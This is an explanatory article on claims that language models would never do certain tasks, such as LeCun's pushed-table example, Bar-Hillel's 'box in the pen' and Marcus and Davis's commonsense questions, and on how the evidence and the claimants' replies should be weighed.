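# Claims that language models would never do a particular task, and what their authors said when models did it

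## What an impossibility claim says and what would contradict it

A language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. Since 2020, several well-known researchers have named tasks that they believed no language model would ever do, or at least none built like current ones. Their examples include saying what happens to an object when someone pushes the table under it (from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist), counting the letters in a word, and planning how to restack a pile of blocks. Later models did many of these tasks. Some of the researchers then conceded, while others replied that the success did not address their point. Judging these responses requires establishing what each researcher had claimed and how much a correct answer can show.

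### How the models work, and what changed after 2019

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used about 50,000 different tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token comes next. Engineers train it on text that people have already written, so the correct next token is known. For the sentence "the kettle is on the stove", the training software feeds in the first five words, looks up the probability p that the model gave to "stove", and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that p rises slightly. Over billions of such steps, training lowers the average of −log p. Nobody enters facts about kettles, so anything the parameters encode about them is there because it improved the predictions.

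A person gives the model a text, called the prompt. The software picks the next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The pick is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce right answers on some runs and wrong ones on others.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and tended to drift off topic. To get it to do a particular job, users generally had to train it further on examples. GPT-3 was 116 times larger, and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who spent weeks testing it, found that it could often do a job after being given only a description or a few examples in the prompt. Gwern had read 50 to 100 of GPT-2's poems to find one worth keeping, but needed to read only about five of GPT-3's. From 2022, OpenAI and other companies also trained their models on human ratings of answers, which made them much better at following instructions.

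Researchers also found in 2022 that models did better on simple logic and arithmetic when the prompt asked them to write out their working first, which is called a chain of thought. Reasoning models, the first of which to be released publicly was OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, write a long chain of thought without being asked. They do this because their makers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to answers that scored well. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's reasoning models solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, and that researchers continued to dispute whether the chain of thought reflects what happens inside the model. Many current products also pass work to ordinary software, such as a program that checks proofs. A 2020 claim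 about systems that only predict text therefore does not automatically apply to the systems people use now.

### Never, not yet, and not before 2030

Take the task of reading a knitting pattern and working out how many stitches remain on the needle at the end. A critic of language models might write any of these sentences:

- "No language model will ever get the stitch count right." This is an impossibility claim: no language model, or none built in a stated way, will ever do a named task.
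- "GPT-3 gets the stitch count wrong." This is a failure report. It concerns a model that exists, and it contains no claim about later ones.
- "No language model will get the stitch count right before 2030." This is a dated forecast.

If a model counts the stitches in 2027, the impossibility claim and the dated forecast are both wrong, but the failure report is still true. If the first success comes in 2031, only the impossibility claim is wrong. Small qualifications matter as much as dates. Someone who wrote "no model trained only on text" can fairly say that a model also trained on video doesn't contradict the claim. Hardly anyone who makes an impossibility claim says how often a model must succeed before it counts as doing the task, so both sides can choose a success rate afterwards.

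People often quote critics as having said "never" when the critics had reported a failure. In *My Bet*, a June 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described a cycle in which critics find something the newest model gets wrong and argue that this is a task "mere clever pattern-matchers will never complete". He chiefly had in mind the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. But the same post reprints Marcus's January 2020 verdict on GPT-2, that the experiment of learning from text alone had failed "so far". In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus also objected that Alexander had credited him with a proof, when he had called the failures "evidence (not proof)" for trying other approaches.

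Marcus had the stronger argument in that exchange, though by less than his wording suggests. Days earlier, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he had called language models on their own "inherently weak" at understanding the physical and psychological world. "Inherently" implies much more than that existing models had failed, but the sentence names no task on which a later model could be tested. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Marcus for tasks that even a GPT-10 would do poorly if nobody added new ideas. Marcus replied that he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters, provided that it was merely a bigger GPT-3.

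### The argument most impossibility claims share

Most impossibility claims rest on the same argument: the task requires X, and training on text cannot supply X, so no language model will do the task. Critics give different answers for X, such as experience of the physical world or a link between words and the things they stand for.

The argument is older than language models. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation, considered a story in which a child finds his toy box and "the box was in the pen". "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen, and Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to pick the playpen. Readers can because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. When colleagues proposed giving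 the machine that knowledge, Bar-Hillel replied that they were asking for a universal encyclopedia, which was "utterly chimerical" because people know an endless number of facts. For example, anyone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Bar-Hillel conceded that someone could write a program just to get this one sentence right, but said that the futility of doing so "would show itself in the next example".

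The claim looked safe for sixty years. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025, first published in 2020) gave translation systems ambiguous Chinese sentences, each with a correct and a wrong English version. The systems preferred the correct version at most 60.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Later systems contradicted the claim, but not consistently. In *You, human* (2024), the translator Farrell tested Bar-Hillel's story in Italian. Google Translate and DeepL chose a word for an enclosure, while GPT-4 chose the writing tool. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It had models pick the right sense of English words in context from a supplied list. The best model reached 95.6%, and professional lexicographers often disagreed with one another on the hard items that remained.

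Bar-Hillel was wrong about choosing the sense of a word, but translating one sentence correctly does not settle his larger conclusion. In 1960 he wrote that fully automatic translation would not reach human quality in "the foreseeable future", and two years later Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that its quality "will never approach that of qualified human translators". *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) collects texts, images, recordings and videos that strong systems still fail on.

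The success also doesn't show where the argument went wrong. Its two premises together imply a false conclusion, so at least one of them is false, but it could be either. Perhaps text does supply relative sizes, because people have written so much about things inside other things. Or perhaps choosing the playpen meaning never required knowing sizes, and the words "toy" and "Little John" were enough to make that meaning more probable. Farrell leans towards this second explanation, word association, and concludes that Bar-Hillel is still right about machines, which have only the surrounding words to go on.

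Bar-Hillel happened to supply a further test that can help separate the two explanations. The pen is a writing tool in "the pen was in the inkstand" and an enclosure in "the inkstand was in the pen". Both sentences use the same words, so a program that relies only on which words appear together will choose the same sense both times. A model that gets both right, and keeps getting such pairs right with other objects, has something that functions as knowledge of sizes. Whether that counts as understanding is a separate question, which a critic who wants to make a testable claim would do better to leave out of X.

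### What one answer can prove

A wrong answer is weak evidence of inability. Gwern (2020) wrote in a tweet that July: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." The prompt may have been unclear, or random sampling may have picked an unlikely token. Sometimes the model is continuing a different kind of text from the one the tester had in mind. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, by Arram Sabeti, reprints an exchange in which the programmer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 how many eyes the sun has and it answered that the sun has one. GPT-3 could have been continuing a quiz in which every question gets a straight answer, which is a common sort of text. Gwern notes that a user can state in the prompt that nonsense questions should go unanswered.

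Changing the prompt can substantially change a model's score on a whole benchmark. GPT-3 did worse than chance in OpenAI's paper on Word in Context, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Gwern reports that it exceeded 70% with better prompts. The parameters were the same, so the low score reflected the prompt as much as the model. Someone would have to try every possible prompt to establish inability by testing alone. Failed attempts can make an impossibility claim more plausible, but the claim has to rest on an argument like the one above.

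Gwern's rule can be abused by trying prompts until one works. Two computer scientists, Saraswat and Davis, argued over ChatGPT's answer to a Winograd schema, a question that takes common sense to tell whom or what a pronoun refers to. Ernest Davis, who often writes with Marcus, denied that a model passes when "docile humans are willing to experiment with a range of prompts" until the right answer turns up. The arithmetic supports him. If a model guesses, with probability p of being right each time, the chance of at least one right answer in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With two equally likely answers and five tries, that is 97%. The person trying the prompts knows the answer and stops when it appears, so the success is partly theirs.

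The remedy is to settle on the prompt first and then ask many questions once each. A guesser gets ten two-choice questions right in a row about one time in a thousand. The choice of questions also matters. Davis pointed out that when Alexander retested Marcus's examples on a newer model, he used only those the old model had got wrong, which hid any question on which the newer model had got worse. If two equally good models each answer a random half of the questions correctly, the second will still get about half of the first one's failures right, which will look like progress.

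Published failures also make poor retests because, once a question is on the web, it and its answer can end up in the next model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Alexander partly guarded against this by trying a similar new question alongside each old one. Bar-Hillel's phrase "the next example" refers to such a question, a newly written problem of the same kind that the model cannot have met in training. The strongest evidence against an impossibility claim is therefore a model of the kind the author named succeeding on such problems well above chance, with a prompt that nobody tuned to the answers.

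When a model does the task, authors mostly respond in one of three ways. A concession is a public statement that the claim was wrong. In a robustness reply, the author says the claim was always about reliable success across variations, which solving the original example does not show. In a disputed demonstration, the author denies that the output counts, for instance because the model had memorised the answer, engineers had added it by hand, or outside tools had produced it. Opponents tend to call anything short of a concession moving the goalposts. Whether that is fair depends mostly on what the author wrote before the model succeeded.

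## LeCun's object on a pushed table

Yann LeCun made one of the most quoted claims of this kind on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. He argued that a language model would never learn something obvious to people: if someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He said that even a machine "as powerful as it could be", a "GPT-5000", would fail to learn this because "that information is just not present in any text".

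LeCun's claim is easier to check than most impossibility claims because he named a task and a kind of system (one trained only on text), ruled out more computing power as a remedy, and gave his reason. He also knew the technology well. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, and for years he had promoted self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting hidden parts of its data. Language models learn this way too. LeCun accepted prediction as a way of learning but doubted that predicting text would teach a machine about the physical world.

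### The argument from missing text

The argument has three premises:

1. People know that an object on a table moves when the table does.
2. This fact appears in no text.
3. A model trained only on text cannot learn a fact that appears in no text.

The first premise is true only if friction can accelerate the object as fast as the table, a condition that matters later for testing. If the object has mass m and the table accelerates at a, the object needs a force of ma to keep up. Friction can supply at most μmg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures how well the two surfaces grip. The mass cancels, so the object keeps up when a ≤ μg. With μ at 0.4, the limit is about 4 metres per second squared. A cup therefore moves with the table when the table is pushed gently, but is left behind when the table is jerked hard. Most people have a feel for this without doing the calculation,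 and that feel is what LeCun meant by common sense.

The second premise is false if taken literally, since a crate on the bed of an accelerating truck is a standard exercise in introductory mechanics. People also put transcripts of LeCun's interview on the web, so later models may have been trained on both his question and its answer. Neither point weakens the argument much, because LeCun could have picked any of countless other everyday facts. Like Bar-Hillel, who dismissed the idea of a universal encyclopedia, he thought it "basically hopeless" to give a machine common sense by writing all such facts down.

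The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, where "present in text" can mean two things. If it means that some sentence states the fact, then many facts are missing from text, but it doesn't follow that a model can't learn them. If it means that the fact affects what people write, then the third premise is close to a truism, but the second becomes a much stronger claim, about everything anyone has written. For example, a novelist who has a drunk character stumble into a dinner table will probably go on to mention spilled wine. Training therefore rewards a model for expecting "spilled" there, whether or not anyone has ever written down the rule about tables.

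*From task structures to world models* (2023) makes the more general point that the patterns in text come partly from grammar and partly from the physical situations that writers saw and took part in. Lex Fridman made a similar point when LeCun returned to his podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Lex Fridman Podcast). LeCun had just told him, "You don't need to communicate the stuff that is common". Fridman replied that it comes through anyway. If he knocked a cup over, someone would make fun of him, and from enough jokes like that a reader could infer that gravity works and that mugs break. LeCun answered that most of what people learn about such things when they are babies is "just not present in text". People do leave out what everyone knows, but it still affects what they write next, as with the wine.

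### What a model can recover without being told

The most direct evidence on whether this happens in practice comes from a board game in which each action changes the state of things, much as pushing a table does. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips every opposing disc that it traps in a line, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, which change with every turn. Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model only on lists of moves such as "C3" and "D4". The lists contain no description of the board, the discs or the flipping.

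The model, Othello-GPT, learned to continue games with legal moves. To test whether it had memorised sequences, Li and colleagues retrained it with a quarter of the game tree missing, so it never saw many of the possible positions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that 99.98% of its moves were legal when they tested it on ordinary games. A model that worked by looking up memorised sequences would have had nothing to look up for the missing positions. Li and colleagues also read the state of the board from activity inside the network, and when they altered that activity to match a different board, the model's moves changed to suit the new board.

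LeCun's third premise is therefore false as a general principle. The training data never included the state of the board, but the model recovered it because it affected which move came next. Othello is about as favourable a case as one could design, though, because it has exact rules, every transcript depends on them, and the model saw millions of games. How much a model can learn about tables from novels and news reports depends on how often the behaviour of tables affects what people write.

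Some physical facts may hardly ever come up in writing. *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024) tested models on how writing looks to the eye. They could describe the letter H correctly but had trouble saying what it would look like folded along its horizontal axis, which people rarely have reason to write about. *PIGLeT* (2021) had earlier found that T5, a text model from Google, struggled to predict what would happen to a mug in a simulated house when its training on the simulation had not included mugs. Its authors suspected that reading about mugs might not be enough. Both papers report failures of particular models, but they suggest that LeCun would have had a stronger case if he had chosen a fact that seldom matters to a story, since pushed tables matter fairly often because things fall off them.

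### Who tested the table example

There is little published evidence that LeCun's prediction about the pushed table failed, though people often cite it as a failure. In *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay on where AI was heading, Aschenbrenner (2024) writes that LeCun had predicted that "even GPT-5000" would be unable to reason about physical interactions, and that GPT-4 "obviously does it with ease a year later". Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, is very probably right about GPT-4, but he doesn't give a prompt, the model's answer or any variants of the question. He also omits LeCun's condition that the model learn only from text. GPT-4 could take images as input, so it was not a clean test of LeCun's claim.

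*Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) reprints a fuller example that depends on the same principle. The user tells GPT-4 that he is in his room, puts an ice cube in a glass of water, puts the glass in a black box and carries the box to the living room. There he takes out the glass, pours its contents on the floor, puts the glass back in the box and takes the box to the kitchen. He asks where the ice cube is now and where it will be in twenty minutes. GPT-4 answers that it is on the living-room floor and will probably be water there in twenty minutes.

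This is a better question than LeCun's. The cube moves because the glass does, and the glass moves because the box does, until the pouring separates them. A model that just named the last place in the story would have answered "the kitchen". This is still only one question with one printed answer, and the authors concede that someone could attribute that answer to superficial pattern recognition, so they go on to discuss Othello-GPT.

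A proper test of the table example would be easy to run, with a few dozen new versions of the question, including some for which "it moves too" is wrong. The table might be bolted to the floor, or someone might jerk it very hard. The object might be a marble, or a lamp that hangs from the ceiling just above the table top. A correct answer about the lamp would show more than a correct answer to LeCun's original question.

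### Gears in a row and gears in a ring

LeCun's own 2023 puzzles work better as tests, because the shortcut that solves one fails on the other. Both involve meshed gears, each of which turns its neighbour in the opposite direction. In the first, the gears stand in a numbered row, so their directions alternate. Two gears turn the same way if their numbers differ by an even number, and opposite ways otherwise. Someone who has noticed this can answer for a row of any length without picturing it.

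The second puzzle has seven gears in a closed ring, so gear 7 also meshes with gear 1. Meshed gears turn in opposite directions, so going around the ring, gear 7 would have to turn the same way as gear 1. But those two gears also mesh, so the ring is stuck. The argument also works for gears of different sizes. Let v be the speed of gear 1's teeth, positive for clockwise. Meshing teeth move together, so the rim speed of gear 2 is −v, that of gear 3 is v, and the sign changes with each further step around the ring. After seven steps we are back at gear 1 with −v, so v = −v and v = 0. With eight gears the sign changes eight times, the condition becomes v = v, and the ring turns freely.

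A model that only alternates directions will solve the row but will also assign a direction to every gear in the ring, even when the ring is locked. A model that has picked up the phrase "a ring of gears locks" will be right about a ring of seven gears and wrong about a ring of eight. A useful test therefore mixes rows and rings of various lengths, much as Bar-Hillel's two sentences about a pen and an inkstand are more useful as a pair.

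The gear problem doesn't test the argument from missing text, because many books explain that meshed gears turn in opposite directions, and the rest follows by reasoning. LeCun made a separate argument about reasoning. He told Fridman in 2024 that a language model uses the same amount of computation on each token whether the question is easy, hard or impossible, and he expected systems that can plan an answer to have a blueprint "extremely different" from that of models that predict one token after another. The reasoning models that companies began releasing that September do use more computation on harder problems, but only by writing more tokens, one after another.

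### From the table to video, robots and world models

LeCun kept the general argument after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. At the Viva Tech conference in Paris that June, he said that language models had no understanding of the underlying reality "because they are purely trained on text", as Citi Newsroom reported. By January 2024 he had changed his examples. In his slides (LeCun, 2024), he pointed out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, a 10-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table in one go, and a house cat can plan complex actions.

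LeCun returned to the pushed table in his March 2024 conversation with Fridman, this time to illustrate how a person uses what he calls a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. He said he can predict that an object on the table will move if he pushes it with a certain force, and that the table itself probably won't move if he pushes it with the same force. He neither repeated nor withdrew his prediction about GPT-5000 at that point.

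LeCun softened his claim elsewhere in that conversation. He accepted that a model could probably learn from reading that nobody can get from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers. People seldom write that physical fact down, so he was conceding that text can teach at least some facts of this kind. He now said that "most of the information of this type" was missing from text, whereas in 2022 he had said it was absent from "any text". Asked whether one could build a world model by predicting words, he said "most probably no", which is a much weaker claim than saying it could never be done.

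He also described how a model might succeed without understanding. A language model could plan a trip to Paris, he said, "if you train it for it". He said companies train models on the questions most people ask, which produces "a giant lookup table essentially". This would explain a correct answer about the pushed table, particularly after the example became famous. The suspicion is reasonable for any single answer, but if critics apply it to every success, no output can count as evidence against their claim. Testing models on new examples avoids this problem, and on new examples Othello-GPT did something that no lookup table could have done.

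LeCun now relied most on an argument about quantities of data. A large model had trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about 20 megabytes a second. That comes to about 10^15 bytes, fifty times as much as the model's text. Fridman objected that language is compressed, so a byte of it holds more. LeCun agreed, but said that compressed data is less redundant and that self-supervised learning exploits redundancy.

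Such byte counts are hard to interpret. Much of what reaches the eye is detail like carpet texture and moving leaves, which LeCun's alternative to language models, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is designed to discard. A JEPA network turns its input into an abstract summary and learns to predict the summary of what is missing, ignoring unpredictable details. If most visual bytes are worth discarding, a child's fiftyfold advantage in bytes is weak evidence that the child has had more information about tables than a language model.

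LeCun revised the child's total to roughly 10^14 bytes in a debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, held around the time LeCun announced his departure from Meta in November 2025. The Decoder, which reported the debate, notes that this is about as much as the largest language models train on. (Its report still gives a rate of 20 megabytes a second, which over 16,000 hours would make 10^15 bytes.) With the totals equal, LeCun can no longer argue that there is too little text and has to argue that a child gets more physical understanding from the same amount of data because the data is of a different kind.

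Brown argued that simple rules can produce complex results at scale, as evolution does, and pointed out that models were solving Math Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. LeCun replied that text is a special case, because a model can give a probability to every word in a dictionary, but nobody knows how to do that for everything that might happen next in a video. He added that no robot could yet clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher.

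Clearing a table is a much worse test of the 2022 theory than the original example of an object on a pushed table. A robot needs hands, cameras and motor control as well as common sense, so a failure could come from any of these. If the robot succeeds, its makers will almost certainly have trained it on video or physical practice, as LeCun recommends, so its success would not count against the theory. A language model could contradict the original example with a few lines of text.

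In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview in the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun, who was by then running a company devoted to world models, listed three limitations of language models. They try to predict details that can't be predicted, they lack a world model to plan with, and they depend on training for particular questions. The third is a robustness reply. LeCun said there is always a "long tail" of questions outside the training set, on which a system that had seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid". He also said that systems which generate many candidate answers and have a second network pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs", so by his definition their successes wouldn't count against his claims about pure ones. He admitted he was surprised that predicting what comes next "works so well for text".

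Most of this was already in the January 2022 interview, so it would be unfair to call all of it a retreat. LeCun said then that machines should learn how the world works by watching video, that predicting words is manageable because there are only about 100,000 of them, and that nobody knew how to do the same for video frames. He also used the examples of the house cat and the teenage driver. In these later interviews he kept the theory but dropped the claim about the object on the table, which was the only one that a language model's answers could disprove, and he didn't say how that test had turned out.

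In 2019 LeCun defended language models against Gary Marcus's complaints. *some things garymarcus might say*, an account of their quarrels, dates his change of side to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which LeCun "began to channel Marcus". But LeCun had made the argument from missing text in public ten months before that release. The two men also propose different remedies. As The Decoder notes, Marcus would combine neural networks with symbolic rules, whereas LeCun wants networks that learn in a new way. A language model that answers correctly about pushed tables is awkward for both of them, but it doesn't show which remedy is better, or whether either is needed.

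### Models that have also seen pictures

Most leading models now train on images as well as text, so a defender of LeCun could argue that the models learned about tables from photographs.

In 2024 LeCun called the usual ways of adding vision to a language model "hacks", and said that the resulting systems didn't really understand intuitive physics, "at least not at the moment", because they had not learned from video. A still photograph of a cup on a table doesn't show what happens when someone pushes the table. So if a model of this type does know, either it learned from text, which contradicts his 2022 claim that text couldn't teach this, or pictures and text together were enough, in which case the hacks worked better than he expected. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes his call in Paris in February 2025 for systems that learn "intuitive physics um from video". In either case, video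 would still be one way to learn it, but no longer the only way.

There is some evidence that language models know a fair amount about the physical world. *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026) put a model trained on text and images in control of a robot. When the robot drove forward and an object left the camera's view, the model correctly inferred where the object should now be. LeCun had said that this kind of ability, keeping track of an unseen object relative to a moving body, would have to come from watching the world. When told to knock over a penguin, the model drove the robot into it, backed up to see whether it had fallen, and hit it again when it hadn't. The study was short and exploratory, testing one model on a few tasks, and its authors call for more controlled experiments.

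Settling the original claim requires a model trained only on text. The existing ones are getting old, but someone could train a new one. *PIGLeT* shows how to make the test strict. It removed every sentence containing the word "mug" from the training text, and its system, which had separately practised on objects in a simulated house, still predicted what would happen to mugs with 80% accuracy. A similar filter could remove every passage in which furniture moves with something on it. If a model trained only on the remaining text still correctly predicted what happens to the cup, LeCun's third premise would be false for his own example.

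## Marcus and Davis's everyday questions

LeCun thought language models failed because text leaves so much out, but Gary Marcus blamed the models themselves. He published his questions for GPT-2 in January 2020, in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an essay in The Gradient. In a footnote he called it "absurd" to excuse GPT-2 because it had never seen pictures, since people can imagine a whole scene from a six-word story. Marcus is a nativist, meaning he thinks intelligence needs some built-in structure, such as a framework for objects, space, time and causes. GPT-2 started with almost none and learned from 40 gigabytes of web text, so he treated it as a test of the view, which he associated with John Locke, that experience is enough.

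GPT-2 passed some of the test. It continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and it was also right about Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. Marcus then tried five places that he expected to be rarer in the training text. GPT-2 gave the right language only for Figueres, in Spain, and it answered "English" for Hamburg. It also answered that two trophies plus one made five. Its answers changed from run to run. When told that a man came from Delphi and that Delphi is in Greece, it gave his likely language as Greek, then Latin, then "Coptic Arabic". It scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus had introduced the month before.

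Marcus concluded that this test of Locke's hypothesis had failed "so far" and that it was time to "consider investing in different approaches". He was therefore using his questions to report GPT-2's failures. Even when he named a general ability, keeping track of objects and events over time, he wrote only that it "lies outside the scope of GPT-2". His statement in The Gradient that "prediction does not equal understanding" does apply to every language model, but it doesn't mention a particular task, so a correct answer about trophies could not refute it.

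### Grape juice and a table too wide for the door

GPT-3 came out a few months later. In August 2020, Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that the model had the same weaknesses. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. In the best-known prompt, you absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another, you need to get a dining table through a living-room doorway that is too narrow for it. GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half and removing the top half, although tipping the table on its side would usually work.

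Most of the article's conclusions are about GPT-3, which Marcus and Davis called "a fluent spouter of bullshit" and not "a reliable interpreter of the world". They came closest to an impossibility claim when they wrote that more data makes a model more fluent but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". That claim also covers later models, but nobody could test it without first agreeing on how trustworthy a model would have to be.

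Marcus and Davis attributed the grape juice answer to word patterns, since people in stories who can't smell their drink and swallow it anyway tend to come to harm. The full results, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, support this explanation better than the article does. They include the same story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of grape juice. Set to pick the most probable token every time, GPT-3 had the drinker end up in hospital in all three versions, and Marcus and Davis marked all three as successes. But it gave much the same ending whatever the drink was, so the three right answers are no better evidence that it knew about poisons than the wrong one is.

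The full results also show how much GPT-3's answers depended on chance. Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once at that fixed setting (a "temperature" of 0) and once with some randomness. The answer involving the saw came from the fixed setting. On the other run, GPT-3 replied that you would have to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. When asked about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, GPT-3 gave a sensible answer at the fixed setting and digressed about cremation at the random one. In both cases the article printed the failure, though it linked to the complete list.

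Of 157 tests, 71 were successes, 70 were failures and 16 were in between. Marcus and Davis called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had chosen hard questions and had thrown out any that AI Dungeon, a game running on a version of GPT-3, answered sensibly. The list is good evidence that GPT-3 made such mistakes, but little evidence of how often it made them.

Marcus and Davis expected people to object that a better prompt would fix the answers, and they gave an example of one. When they asked GPT-3 to say whether the mixture was dangerous or safe, it chose safe. They replied in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that "you have no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work. This doesn't contradict Gwern's rule that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge, because Gwern wanted to know what the model had learned, while they wanted to know whether someone who doesn't already have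 the answer could rely on it. They were clearly right that such a person couldn't rely on GPT-3. One of their arithmetic prompts failed because of a stray space at the end and succeeded once they deleted it.

### Alexander's rerun, item by item

People soon began putting the old questions to new models. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a blogger gave GPT-3 some of the GPT-2 questions, framed as a conversation with Stephen Hawking, and it handled them all well. The rerun Marcus replied to came from Scott Alexander in June 2022, in an Astral Codex Ten post explaining why he had agreed to bet with a reader, Vitor, on progress in image models.

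There, Alexander described a cycle in which a bigger model does the supposedly impossible task within months or years, and the critics then find a slightly less trivial failure. To illustrate it, he gave OpenAI's latest version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that the original GPT-3 had failed.

| Situation in the prompt | Older model's answer | Answer in June 2022 | Alexander's mark |
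|---|---|---|---|
| **Failed by GPT-2** | | | |
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | Five | Three | Right |
| Four plates with one cookie on each | 24 | 4 | Right |
| Keys left in a pub | In a tower in England | In the speaker's purse | Wrong |
| A bottle breaks and all the water comes out | Some drops of beer remain | A third of a litre remains | Wrong |
| Drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle | You get sick of it | You will probably die | Right |
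| An anvil lands on your foot | Cramp | Bleeding | Doubtful |
| Fluent language, raised in Mykonos | Creole | Greek | Right |
| Fluent language, raised in Trenton | Spanish | Spanish | Doubtful |
| Fluent language, raised in Hamburg | English | German | Right |
| **Failed by the original GPT-3** | | | |
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | The drinker dies | The drinker takes a sip to check the taste | Right |
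| Table wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half | Take the legs off the table | Right |
| Lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit | Wears the bathing suit to court | Wears it, with a warning and some excuses | Half |
| Buying a top for Jack, who has one | "He will get a top" | "He will like a bottom" | Wrong |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's | Right |
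| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | It falls on the floor, then cremation | The ash makes the drink bitter | Right |

That makes five to seven out of nine and 4.5 out of six. The marking was somewhat generous. The answer about the speaker from Hamburg got full marks for fluent German, even though the speaker added that she was not a native speaker. Alexander gave half credit to the answer about the lawyer because it said that a bathing suit is not normal court attire, even though it then suggested how the lawyer might defend the choice. Marcus counted the same answer among his examples that were still valid.

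Rewording changed two results, although Alexander left the new answers out of his totals. He argued that Spanish was a reasonable guess for Trenton, since Americans don't normally tell one another that they speak fluent English. When he asked instead for the first language of someone who grew up there, the model said English. The question about the keys took two rewordings. The first, about keys left on a table in a bar, produced the answer that by the next morning they would be "gone". The model said that they were on the table in the bar only when he wrote it as a question followed by "A:". Only someone who already knew the answer would have stopped at this third attempt, though a defender of GPT-3 can fairly say that the model had the information all along.

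Alexander wrote that he tried similar new questions and found no sign that OpenAI had corrected the published examples by hand, but he didn't print his questions. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) had raised that suspicion in March of that year, reporting that a question which used to get wild answers now got the same sensible one every time.

Two of his four clear successes on the GPT-3 questions are less impressive than they look. The original GPT-3 had already answered the table and lemonade questions sensibly, each at one of its two settings, so running it again might have fixed those too. It is also unclear whether size made the difference, despite the post's title, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*. Alexander described the new model as bigger, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

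### The same 2022 model on the whole list

Davis and Marcus then ran the whole list, about 80 questions without duplicates, and reported in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) that successes had risen only from 45% to 50%. They agreed that the new version was less likely to give bizarre answers or wander off the subject. On Alexander's six GPT-3 questions, they got three successes, two failures and one flawed answer, which included a warning that the juice was "not going to taste great".

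Testing the full list was the right way to look for backsliding, but the 2020 figure combines two settings with very different results. By Marcus and Davis's own grading, the original GPT-3 succeeded on 48 of 82 tests (59%) at temperature 0, but only 23 of 75 (31%) at the random setting. The 2022 run used a random setting throughout. Compared with only the 2020 tests at the random setting, the success rate rose by 19 percentage points rather than five. The 19 points are approximate because the two random settings were not identical and the questions changed a little, but "only a slight improvement" understates the gain.

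Their example of backsliding has the same problem. The model has to work out how many frogs are on a log after two of the six leave and three join. The 2020 model's answer was seven, which is right, and the 2022 model's was five. But the seven came from temperature 0, where the model makes no random choices, and the five came from a single random draw. The new model may well have got worse at this question, but showing that would take many more draws.

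Some questions stayed hard, including those about what an astronaut on the Moon sees when she looks towards Earth during an eclipse. The original GPT-3 failed all eight tests of this kind, and the 2022 version failed all four. In one of those four, the astronaut was on the far side of the Moon, where the Earth is never visible, but the model answered that she would see the Moon's shadow cross the Earth. That would have been a good answer for an astronaut on the near side. These questions resemble Bar-Hillel's pair about the pen and the inkstand, because the same phrase about shadows can't be right on both sides of the Moon.

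### Examples and classes

Marcus replied to Alexander in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. He accepted that some of the examples had gone away and that models were probably more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he argued that the examples stood for types of problem, and that "the general problems have not" gone away. He listed six: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. He attributed them all to language models' lack of a model of the world, and saw "zero qualitative change" from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He wrote that he could retire if that ever changed.

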